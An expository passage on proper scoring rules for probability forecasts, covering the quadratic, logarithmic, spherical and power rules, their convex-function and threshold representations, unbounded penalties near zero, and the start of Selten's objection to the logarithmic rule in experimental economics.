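# Proper scoring rules for probability forecasts and Selten's objection to unbounded penalties near zero

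## Probability forecasts, scores and what makes a scoring rule proper

A probability forecast states how likely each possible outcome of an uncertain event is, such as a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to such a forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services and forecasting websites use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists use them to find out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. The central property in the theory is properness. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score from stating what they actually believe.

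Many scoring rules are proper. The two best known are the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, and the logarithmic rule. They differ most when a forecast gave almost no probability to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the quadratic penalty has a maximum. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten considered the unlimited penalty reason enough to reject the logarithmic rule.

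### Scoring a "10% chance"

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains. The rain would have proved a forecast of "it will stay dry" wrong, but it doesn't prove this one wrong, because about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. Still, 60% would have been a better forecast for that day. Scores therefore have to be graded rather than simply right or wrong, and we need many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck by the average score.

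Suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. A forecast is a list of probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ that add up to 1, and $S(p, i)$ is its score when outcome $i$ occurs. Higher scores are better throughout this report, as in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Much of the literature reverses the sign, so that lower scores are better, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent work does so. A penalty is the amount by which a forecast's score falls short of the score for a forecast of 100% on the actual outcome.

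The obvious rule is to hand over the probability itself: a forecaster who gave 70% to sunshine scores 0.7 if the sun shines. This is the linear rule, $S(p,i) = p_i$, and it fails. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, works through the failure with a friend who knows about weather and believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports exactly that, she expects to score

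$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.54.$$

If she instead claims to be certain of sunshine, she scores 1 with probability 70% and nothing otherwise, so she expects 0.70. Lying pays.

Under the linear rule, the expected score is an average of the believed probabilities, weighted by the reported probabilities, so a forecaster maximizes it by reporting 100% for the outcome they think most likely. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 10% does best by saying 0% (expected score 0.90, against 0.82 for honesty). Someone who thinks an event 51% likely says 100%, and so does someone who thinks it 99% likely, so readers can't tell the two apart.

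Penalizing forecasters by the absolute distance between forecast and outcome has the same defect. If the outcome is written as a list with 1 for the event that occurred and 0 elsewhere, the absolute differences between the forecast and this list sum to $2(1 - p_i)$, which is a constant minus twice the linear score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the "probability score" that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger published in 1999 resembles the linear rule and is also improper.

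### Proper and strictly proper

Let $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ be the probabilities that the forecaster believes. The expected score of reporting $p$ while believing $r$ is

$$V(p \mid r) = \sum_i r_i \, S(p, i).$$

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief. If $V(p \mid r)$ is the expected score from reporting $p$ when the true belief is $r$, this means that $V(r \mid r) \ge V(p \mid r)$ for every $p$ and $r$. The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = r$, so that every other report has a lower expected score.

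The difference between proper and strictly proper rules matters because properness alone is a weak requirement. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper, since no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it gives forecasters no reason to be honest. The zero-one rule gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs and 0 if it does not. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes a yes-or-no event has a 70% chance of happening expects the same score from reporting 55%, 70% or 100%. The rule is therefore proper, but it reveals only which outcome the forecaster thinks is most likely.

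Terminology varies by author. Neyman calls a rule "proper" when most sources would call it "strictly proper", and uses "weakly proper" for the looser notion. Selten calls a strictly proper rule "incentive compatible".

The definition assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, as Border explains in the economics lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*. A forecaster who dislikes risk and is scored in money may move the report towards the middle to even out the possible payments. If the scorer knows how the forecaster values money, paying sums whose value to the forecaster equals the intended score restores the incentive to report honestly.

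A proper scoring rule stays proper if we multiply every score by the same positive number or add the same constant to all of them, because neither change affects the best report. A penalty of 2 under one rule therefore cannot be compared directly with a penalty of 4.6 under another. We can still compare the shapes of the penalties, or how fast each grows as the forecast gets worse.

### Four rules that work

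Four strictly proper rules, or families of rules, come up again and again. For a forecast $p$ and an actual outcome $i$:

- Quadratic rule: $S(p,i) = 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$
- Logarithmic rule: $S(p,i) = \ln p_i$
- Spherical rule: $S(p,i) = p_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$
- Power rule, with a parameter $\alpha > 1$: $S(p,i) = \alpha\, p_i^{\alpha-1} - (\alpha-1)\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$

The formula for the quadratic rule looks arbitrary until one rearranges it. It equals minus the squared distance between the forecast and the perfect forecast:

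$$2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 - 1 = -\Big[(1-p_i)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} p_j^2\Big].$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, which gives 100% to something that did not happen, scores −2. For yes-or-no events, many people count only the squared error on "yes". This halves the penalty and gives a range of 0 to 1, so the same forecast can have a Brier score of 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the convention.

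The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the other three scores also depend on the rest of the forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give sunshine 70%, but the first gives cloud 20% and rain 10%, while the second gives cloud the full 30%. If the sun shines, both score $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ under the logarithmic rule. Under the quadratic rule, the first scores −0.14 and the second −0.18, because the second put all the remaining probability on one outcome.

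The spherical rule divides the linear score by $\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$, the length of the forecast vector $p$. This removes the gain from exaggeration, because concentrating probability on one outcome makes the vector longer. The expected score is the length of $r$ times the cosine of the angle between $r$ and $p$, so it is greatest when the two vectors point the same way. Since the entries of each vector add up to 1, this happens only when $p$ equals $r$, and the rule is therefore strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to work in psychology by Roby in 1964.

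The power rule is a family of scoring rules, one for each $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the quadratic rule apart from the constant −1. As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, the differences between scores shrink. Subtracting 1 from the score and dividing by $\alpha - 1$ undoes the shrinking, and the result tends to $\ln p_i$, the logarithmic score. The family therefore connects the quadratic and logarithmic rules continuously.

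### What a wrong forecast costs in expectation

Strict properness means that any report other than the true belief loses something on average. The amount is the expected score loss,

$$L(p \mid r) = V(r \mid r) - V(p \mid r),$$

which is how much one expects to lose by forecasting $p$ when the true distribution is $r$. A rule is proper exactly when $L$ is never negative, and strictly proper when $L$ is zero only at $p = r$. Here $r$ can stand for a belief, in which case $L$ is the price of lying, or for the real frequencies in the world, in which case $L$ is the price of being mistaken. The algebra is the same for both.

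For the quadratic rule the calculation takes two lines. The expected score of reporting $p$ is

$$V(p \mid r) = 2\sum_i r_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2 - 1,$$

and putting $p = r$ gives $V(r \mid r) = \sum_i r_i^2 - 1$. Subtracting,

$$L(p \mid r) = \sum_i r_i^2 - 2\sum_i r_i p_i + \sum_i p_i^2 = \sum_i (r_i - p_i)^2.$$

Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from misreporting is the squared distance between the forecast and the forecaster's actual beliefs. This sum of squares is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. Neyman's friend, who gained by overclaiming under the linear rule, now loses by it. With beliefs of 70%, 20% and 10%, reporting 100% for sunshine gives an expected loss of $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$.

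For the logarithmic rule the same subtraction gives

$$L(p \mid r) = \sum_i r_i \ln \frac{r_i}{p_i}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It too is never negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$, minus the divergence is at most $\sum_i r_i (p_i / r_i - 1)$, which is at most zero. Unlike the squared distance, the divergence generally changes when $p$ and $r$ are swapped.

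Unlike the squared distance, the divergence is infinite when $r_i$ is positive and $p_i$ is zero. The friend who believes there is a 30% chance of something other than sunshine but reports 100% for sunshine expects to lose 0.14 under the quadratic rule and an infinite amount under the logarithmic one.

The same contrast appears in single penalties. Take a yes-or-no event that occurs, and ask what the forecaster pays for having given it various probabilities:

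| Probability the forecaster gave to the event | Penalty, quadratic rule | Penalty, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.9602 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.9996 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 2 | infinite |

The quadratic and logarithmic penalties both slightly more than triple between the first row and 10%. Below 10%, the quadratic penalty is close to its maximum, so a forecast of 0.01% receives a penalty only 2% larger than a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic penalty doubles between the same two forecasts, and it has no upper limit because each further tenfold reduction in the probability adds another 2.30.

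The rules are proper because large penalties for rare surprises balance small gains the rest of the time. Suppose someone believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.01%. Under the logarithmic rule, they gain about 0.00995 when the event doesn't happen, which is 99 times in 100, and lose an extra 4.61 when it does. Their net expected loss is about 0.036, compared with about 0.0002 under the quadratic rule. If both rules are scaled so that a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no event always receives a penalty of 1, the expected losses are about 0.05 and 0.0004, a ratio of more than a hundred. The quadratic rule therefore gives forecasters only a very weak incentive to distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

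### Where the rules came from

Forecasters gave probabilities well before anyone had a sound way to score them. Border dates the practice to W. E. Cooke, who began giving rough probabilities with forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. In the United States, E. B. Garriott objected that such forecasts "would confuse even the patient interpolator".

The quadratic rule entered meteorology through a US Weather Bureau article, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier complained that existing systems for checking forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that could not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction, and proposed the squared distance between forecast and outcome as a penalty, ranging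 from 0 to 2.

Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, on which the forecaster's average penalty was 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have averaged 0.44. The expected loss formula gives this difference of 0.02 when observed frequencies replace beliefs: $(0.3-0.2)^2 + (0.7-0.8)^2 = 0.02$. By the same formula, a forecaster who said "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would have averaged 0.60. Brier thought that a little experience with the score would soon stop anyone from forecasting only zeros and ones. The Weather Bureau's short-range forecasting section had already tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. There was some grumbling at first, part of which Brier attributed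 to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

Brier's article shows by calculation that, among people who repeat one forecast on every occasion, whoever forecasts the observed frequency gets the lowest penalty. This is a narrower result than properness. Border notes that people generally credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule, but finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with the proof for the logarithmic rule. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1992), a reprint of a 1952 paper that began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, suggests a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions the method's connection with information theory.

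The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the general definition in a short 1956 paper on the value of information, which Waghmare and Ziegel regard as the earliest clear statement of properness in the modern sense. In a later letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as one of paying a weatherman. The payment depends on the probabilities the weatherman announces and the weather that follows, and it has to make him announce the probabilities he really holds.

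McCarthy then extended the problem to a weatherman who can run experiments at his own cost. The client wants him to run the experiments that the client would choose if the client bore the costs. The solution, in McCarthy's summary, amounts to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather, at the odds that held before any experiment. Such a payment can draw out both honest probabilities and the right amount of work.

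The 1956 paper stated, without proof, a theorem that links every proper rule to a convex function. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) generalised the result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, and Border refers readers to them for a full proof. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the word "proper" seems to have come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

### Paying forecasters and comparing them

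A score can be used to get honest probabilities from a forecaster, as with McCarthy's weatherman, or to judge forecasts after the event, as with Brier's ten forecasts. The literature calls the first use elicitation. Meteorologists call the second verification, and most others call it evaluation. Both use the same formulas but place different demands on them.

In elicitation, a scoring rule influences forecasters before the outcome is known, through the score they expect. The choice among strictly proper rules matters in practice because forecasters have to spend effort to find out what they believe, and the rule determines how much they can expect to lose by being careless, and about which probabilities. In theory the choice hardly matters, since reporting one's actual belief is the best report under all of them. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule when the person asking cares about the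 difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives the expert a reason to think hard before assigning such a probability.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the usual way to compare two forecasters, which is to collect their forecasts for the same events, average each forecaster's scores, and prefer the one with the better average. The events must be the same because some are easier to predict than others. A forecaster in a dry climate will score well without knowing much, and Border gives the example of the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who can predict the weather days ahead because Los Angeles weather never changes.

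Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. In Brier's example, the forecaster's skill relative to the constant 30% forecast is $(0.42 - 0.19)/0.42$, or about 55%. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the quadratic rule, the gain from gaming the ratio does shrink as the number of independent forecasts grows.

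*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites work by Ottaviani and Sørensen and by Lichtendahl and Winkler which shows that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have an incentive to misreport. Suppose two people both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and whoever gets the better score wins a prize, with a coin toss if they tie. If one of them reports 70%, the other can report 70% too and win half the time, or report 71% and win whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. This incentive exists even if the scoring rule is proper, because the report with the highest expected score no longer gives the best chance of winning. The distortion can still help the person who asked for the forecasts. The same survey reports a result by Lichtendahl and colleagues that competition makes forecasters rely more on their private information, which makes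 a combined forecast more accurate.

Both rules are regularly used to evaluate forecasts. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) reports that the quadratic score was among the most widely used for rain probabilities and that the US National Weather Service applied a slightly modified version. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic rule and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

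The choice between the quadratic and logarithmic rules matters because they can rank forecasters differently. Both are proper, so under either rule a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will beat everyone else in the long run. But properness does not determine the order of two forecasters who are both wrong, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data one collects. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% each day, and one forecaster always says 0.01% while another always says 5%. Under the quadratic rule, their expected daily losses exceed those of a forecaster who always says 1% by 0.0002 and 0.0032 respectively, so the one who said 0.01% wins easily. Under the logarithmic rule, the excess losses are 0.036 and 0.025, so the one who said 5% wins. Properness cannot settle which of the two forecast better.

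## How proper rules are built, and when their penalties are unbounded

Two proper rules can rank the 0.01% forecaster and the 5% forecaster differently because there are infinitely many proper rules, and they weight parts of the probability scale differently. Every proper rule can be built from a convex function, a curve that bends upwards so that its tangents never rise above it. The scores are heights on those tangents, and the steepness of the curve at its ends determines whether the penalties have a limit.

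### Scores as heights on a tangent

Take a yes-or-no event, let $p$ be the reported probability of "yes", and write $S(p,1)$ for the score if the event happens and $S(p,0)$ for the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes $r$ and reports $p$ expects

$$V(p \mid r) = r\,S(p,1) + (1-r)\,S(p,0).$$

For a fixed report $p$, the expected score plotted against the belief $r$ is a straight line from $S(p,0)$ at $r=0$ to $S(p,1)$ at $r=1$. Each report has its own line.

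Now let $G(r) = V(r \mid r)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster. Under a proper rule, no report does better in expectation than the honest one, so no line rises above $G$. The line for report $p$ meets $G$ at $r = p$, where that report is honest. Because the line never rises above $G$, it is the tangent to $G$ at that point if $G$ is smooth there. $G$ is also convex, because at every point it equals the height of the highest line.

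The scores are the heights of the tangent at its two ends. The tangent at $p$ has slope $G'(p)$, and the right-hand end is a distance $1-p$ away, so

$$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p).$$

The argument also works in reverse. Any convex curve $G$ over the interval from 0 to 1 gives a proper rule, which scores a forecast by the height of the curve's tangent at that forecast, read at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. Since a convex curve never dips below its tangents, no forecaster can expect a score above $G(r)$, and honest forecasters expect exactly that. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. The zero-one rule is not strictly proper because its $G$, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, is a V made of two straight pieces. Reports of 55%, 70% and 100% all lie on the same piece and share a tangent, so they get the same score.

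The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected score loss, $L(p \mid r) = G(r) - V(p \mid r)$. A sharply bending curve moves away from its tangents quickly, so small misreports lead to large expected losses.

Gneiting and Raftery call the result the McCarthy–Savage theorem, after McCarthy's unproved statement of 1956 and a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. They report that Savage considered one of his own formulas "figurative", and they supply a rigorous version. McCarthy recalled in the 1981 letter that Gleason had pointed out an error in McCarthy's 1956 paper that affected the case of only two possible outcomes. McCarthy had already lost interest and never understood exactly what was wrong.

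With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over the set of all forecasts, and the tangent becomes a flat plane. The score for outcome $i$ is the height of that plane over the point where outcome $i$ has probability 100%:

$$S(p,i) = G(p) + G'_i(p) - \sum_j p_j\,G'_j(p),$$

where $G'_i$ is the slope of $G$ in the direction of $p_i$. The quadratic rule comes from $G(p) = \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$, the logarithmic rule from $G(p) = \sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, and the spherical rule from the length of the forecast vector. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that when $G$ is smooth, the function and the rule determine each other. Anyone who can write down a smooth convex function can therefore write down a proper rule.

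### The quadratic and logarithmic curves

For a yes-or-no event it is simplest to use the halved quadratic penalty, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. An honest forecaster expects

$$G(p) = -p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = -p(1-p),$$

with slope $G'(p) = 2p - 1$. Putting these into the tangent formula returns the score we started from:

$$S(p,1) = -p(1-p) + (1-p)(2p-1) = -(1-p)^2.$$

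At a forecast of 20%, for instance, the curve has height −0.16 and slope −0.6. At 100%, the tangent from that point has height −0.64, which is minus the square of 0.8.

For the logarithmic rule, $G(p) = p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope is $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, the logarithm of the odds. Then

$$S(p,1) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\big[\ln p - \ln(1-p)\big] = \ln p.$$

Both curves have height 0 at the two ends and are lowest at 50%, where the quadratic curve reaches −0.25 and the logarithmic curve −0.69. Honest forecasters scored by the logarithmic rule therefore never expect to lose more than 0.69 on a yes-or-no event, however extreme their beliefs.

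The difference is in the slopes at the ends. The quadratic curve has slope −1 at $p = 0$, so its tangent there falls to −1 at $p = 1$. The logarithmic curve becomes vertical as $p$ approaches 0, so its tangents get steeper without limit and reach lower and lower values at $p = 1$. A finite convex curve can be vertical only at its ends, so a proper rule of this kind can impose an infinite penalty only on a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery include this condition in their definition of a regular rule.

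### One threshold at a time

Proper rules for yes-or-no events can also be built from simple decisions. Suppose a farmer protects the crop whenever the forecast chance of frost exceeds a threshold $q$. Protecting on a night without frost costs $q$, and not protecting on a night with frost costs $1-q$. If the true chance of frost is $r$, protecting costs $(1-r)q$ on average and not protecting costs $r(1-q)$. Not protecting therefore costs $r - q$ more on average, so the farmer should protect exactly when $r$ is above $q$.

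We can score a forecaster by this farmer's loss. This rule is proper, because an honest forecast leads the farmer to the choice the forecaster considers best. It isn't strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of $q$ leads to the same choice.

To make it strictly proper, add up the losses of many farmers with different thresholds, and let $w(q)$ be the weight on those whose threshold is $q$. If frost comes after a forecast of $p$, every farmer with a threshold above $p$ has left the crop unprotected and loses $1-q$. If no frost comes, every farmer with a threshold below $p$ has wasted $q$. The penalties are

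$$\int_p^1 (1-q)\,w(q)\,dq \quad \text{and} \quad \int_0^p q\,w(q)\,dq.$$

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form. Such a rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives a short proof. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), Shuford, Albert and Massengill already had the integral in 1966, and Schervish recognised it as a sum over yes-or-no decisions. The mathematics holds even if no one faces these decisions, and whether the weights should match real users' costs is a separate question.

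The weight is the second derivative of the curve $G$. Differentiating $S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)G'(p)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}S(p,1) = G'(p) - G'(p) + (1-p)\,G''(p) = (1-p)\,G''(p),$$

and adding up these changes from $p$ to 1 gives the first of the two penalties above, with $w(q) = G''(q)$. So a rule puts most weight on the thresholds where its curve bends most sharply.

For the quadratic rule, $G''(q) = 2$ at every threshold. For the logarithmic rule,

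$$G''(q) = \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{1-q} = \frac{1}{q(1-q)},$$

which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 10,000 at 0.01%. The zero-one rule has all its weight at 50%. Published constants vary: Buja and colleagues give the quadratic weight as 1, and Gneiting and Raftery print the general weight as $-G''$, a slip of sign, since a convex $G$ would then have negative weights.

Flores and colleagues describe the logarithmic weight as uniform on the log-odds scale. Thresholds with odds between 1:1000 and 1:100 therefore have the same total weight as those between 1:100 and 1:10. The quadratic weight is uniform on the probability scale, so it gives the first band roughly a tenth as much weight as the second.

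### Why the two rules ranked the forecasters differently

The thresholds also give the expected loss from a wrong forecast. If the true chance is $r$ and the forecast is $p$, only farmers whose thresholds lie between $p$ and $r$ make the wrong choice, and each of them loses $|r-q|$ on average. So

$$L(p \mid r) = \int_{\text{between } p \text{ and } r} |r-q|\,w(q)\,dq.$$

If a forecast moves further from the truth in the same direction, more farmers choose wrongly, and none who were already choosing wrongly switch to the right choice. All strictly proper rules therefore agree on which of two forecasts is better when both are too low or both too high. They can disagree only when one is too low and the other too high.

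For the event whose true chance was 1%, the forecast of 0.01% misleads farmers with thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, and the forecast of 5% misleads those with thresholds between 1% and 5%. Under the quadratic rule, the lower band has a total weight of about 0.02 and the upper band about 0.08. Losses in the upper band are also larger, since its thresholds are up to four percentage points from the true chance, so the low forecast scores much better. Under the logarithmic rule, the total weights are about 4.6 for the lower band and 1.7 for the upper. The lower band's greater weight more than offsets the larger individual losses above 1%, so the high forecast scores better.

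Buja and colleagues show that the expected loss from a small error is roughly half the weight at the true probability times the squared error. Someone who believes 50% and reports 50.1% expects to lose about 0.000001 under the quadratic rule and 0.000002 under the logarithmic one. For someone who believes 1% and reports 1.1%, the quadratic loss is still 0.000001, but the logarithmic loss is about 0.000047.

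### When a penalty has a limit

The worst forecast for an event that happens is 0%. It leaves every farmer unprotected, so its penalty includes every threshold:

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)\,w(q)\,dq.$$

For the quadratic rule this is $\int_0^1 2(1-q)\,dq = 1$. For the logarithmic rule the factor $1-q$ cancels and leaves $\int_0^1 \frac{1}{q}\,dq$, which is infinite. Splitting the integral into bands of thresholds shows where the infinity comes from:

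| Thresholds | Share of the quadratic penalty | Share of the logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.17 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.30 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0018 | 2.30 |
| Below 0.01% | 0.0002 | infinite |
| All | 1 | infinite |

Thresholds below 1% contribute only 2% of the largest quadratic penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, each tenfold range of thresholds, such as 0.1% to 1%, contributes the same amount. There are infinitely many such ranges above zero, so the penalty is unbounded.

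Near zero the factor $1-q$ is close to 1, so the penalty for a missed event is bounded if the total weight on thresholds near zero is finite, and unbounded if it is infinite. The same test, applied to thresholds near 100%, covers events that were forecast as almost certain and did not happen. This agrees with the tangent picture, because the total weight between two thresholds is the change in the slope of $G$ between them, so an infinite total means that the curve becomes vertical.

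A rule can pass this test even if its weight rises without limit as the threshold approaches zero, because the total can remain finite. Buja and colleagues describe a rule halfway between the quadratic and the logarithmic, with weight $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Its weight is infinite at zero, but its penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Thresholds below 1% account for about 13% of that penalty.

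In general, if the weight behaves like $q^k$ near zero, the penalty is bounded when $k$ is greater than −1 and unbounded otherwise. The quadratic rule has $k = 0$, the halfway rule has $k = -\tfrac12$, and the logarithmic rule has $k = -1$, the borderline case. Boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one, implicitly uses a proper rule with $k = -\tfrac32$. Its penalty is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is about 10 for a forecast of 1% and 100 for a forecast of 0.01%, where the logarithmic penalty is only 9.2. Buja and colleagues name the logarithmic and boosting rules as the important ones with unbounded penalties, and they think boosting most likely succeeds despite its scoring rule.

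### How closely a bounded rule can follow the logarithm

The power rules, $S_\alpha(p,i) = \alpha\,p_i^{\alpha-1} - (\alpha-1)\sum_j p_j^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, all have bounded penalties, but the rescaled score $(S_\alpha - 1)/(\alpha - 1)$ approaches the logarithmic score $\log p_i$ as $\alpha$ falls to 1.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, a 2014 survey, derives these rules and the logarithm by summing a convex function of each outcome's probability. The function is $x^\alpha$ for the power rules and $x \ln x$ for the logarithm. Neyman explains why the logarithm belongs at $\alpha = 1$, even though $x^\alpha$ is a straight line there. The second derivative of $x^\alpha$ is proportional to $x^{\alpha-2}$, and setting $\alpha = 1$ in $x^{\alpha-2}$ gives $x^{-1}$, the second derivative of $x \ln x$.

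To see the scores themselves converge, subtract 1, divide by $\alpha - 1$, and rearrange:

$$\frac{S_\alpha(p,i) - 1}{\alpha - 1} = \alpha\,\frac{p_i^{\alpha-1} - 1}{\alpha-1} + 1 - \sum_j p_j^\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ falls to 1, the fraction on the right tends to $\ln p_i$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum tends to 1 and cancels the 1 in front of it, leaving the logarithmic score.

A perfect forecast has $S_\alpha = 1$, which rescales to 0. A forecast that puts 100% on the wrong outcome has $S_\alpha = -(\alpha-1)$, which rescales to $-\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The largest possible penalty is therefore $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which is finite for every $\alpha$ above 1 and grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

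For a yes-or-no event that happens, the rescaled penalties are as follows. The first row is the quadratic rule without the halving.

| $\alpha$ | Forecast 1% | Forecast 0.01% | Forecast 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (quadratic) | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.69 | 2.97 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 4.05 | 6.62 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 4.55 | 8.89 | 101 |
| Limit (logarithmic) | 4.61 | 9.21 | infinite |

At $\alpha = 1.001$, the penalty for a forecast of 0.01% is 9.18, within half a percent of the logarithmic penalty, and the maximum penalty is 1001. For any probability above zero, some bounded proper rule gives scores as close as one likes to the logarithmic scores for all forecasts that give the actual outcome at least that probability. The two rules differ substantially only for forecasts that give it less.

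This narrows the possible grounds for objecting to unbounded penalties. Someone who objects only to the infinity can switch to the power rule with $\alpha = 1.001$, which gives a confident miss a penalty of 1001 and keeps almost everything else about the logarithm. Scorers can also keep the logarithm and raise any forecast below a floor to that floor. Someone who finds 1001 as unacceptable as infinity is objecting to the heavy weight on thresholds near zero, which bounded rules can also have.

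Boundedness still matters in proofs. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as forecast, for example if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Researchers usually measure calibration error with the quadratic rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if a method's quadratic calibration error shrinks to zero, so does its calibration error under every bounded proper rule. They state that this excludes the logarithmic rule.

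The proof uses the fact that, under a bounded rule, the expected loss $L(p \mid r)$ is at most a constant times the distance between $p$ and $r$. The logarithmic rule has no such constant. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and the forecast is 0%, the distance is tiny but the expected loss is infinite. For the power rules the constant exists, but it grows with the largest possible penalty, so at $\alpha = 1.01$ the guarantee is about fifty times looser than for the quadratic rule.

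Calibeating means scoring better than another forecaster by at least that forecaster's calibration error. In 2023, Foster and Hart modified their simplest calibeating procedure so that it works under the logarithmic rule.

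## Selten's objection to the logarithmic rule

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected that the logarithmic rule is both insensitive and hypersensitive. A rule is insensitive, in Selten's terms, if a wrong forecast of zero has the same infinite expected loss whether the true probability is close to zero or far from it. It is hypersensitive if tiny differences between tiny probabilities can produce arbitrarily large expected losses. The quadratic rule has neither property. The article also gives four axioms that only the quadratic rule satisfies, but the two objections do not depend on them. They come from a use of scoring rules that has little to do with paying weather forecasters.

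### Scoring theories instead of forecasters

Experimental economists have people play games or choose between gambles for money, and record their choices. Often several theories predict these choices as probabilities, for example that 70% of subjects will take the first gamble. Selten wanted a way to measure which theory had predicted best.

A theory has no private belief to report honestly, but properness still matters because under a strictly proper rule a theory that predicts the true probabilities gets the best expected score. In the expected score loss $L(p \mid r)$, $p$ is now the distribution that a theory predicts, and $r$ is the distribution from which the subjects' choices come.

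Nash equilibrium, the most familiar theory in the field, assumes that each player's behaviour is a best reply to everyone else's. It therefore gives zero probability to any action with a lower payoff, but real subjects do choose such actions. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people often chose dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

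Other theories never predict zero but can come extremely close. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compares five kinds of model on ten published data sets, and several of the models assume that people make a mistake less often when it loses them more. The usual formula gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff and $\lambda$ measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. If two actions differ in payoff by $\Delta$, the worse one has a probability of about $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$ when $\lambda\Delta$ is large. This is about one in 100,000 when $\lambda\Delta$ is 11.5, and one in ten billion when it is 23. Estimating $\lambda$ from ordinary decisions therefore also fixes the predicted probability of blunders, even though the data may contain almost none.

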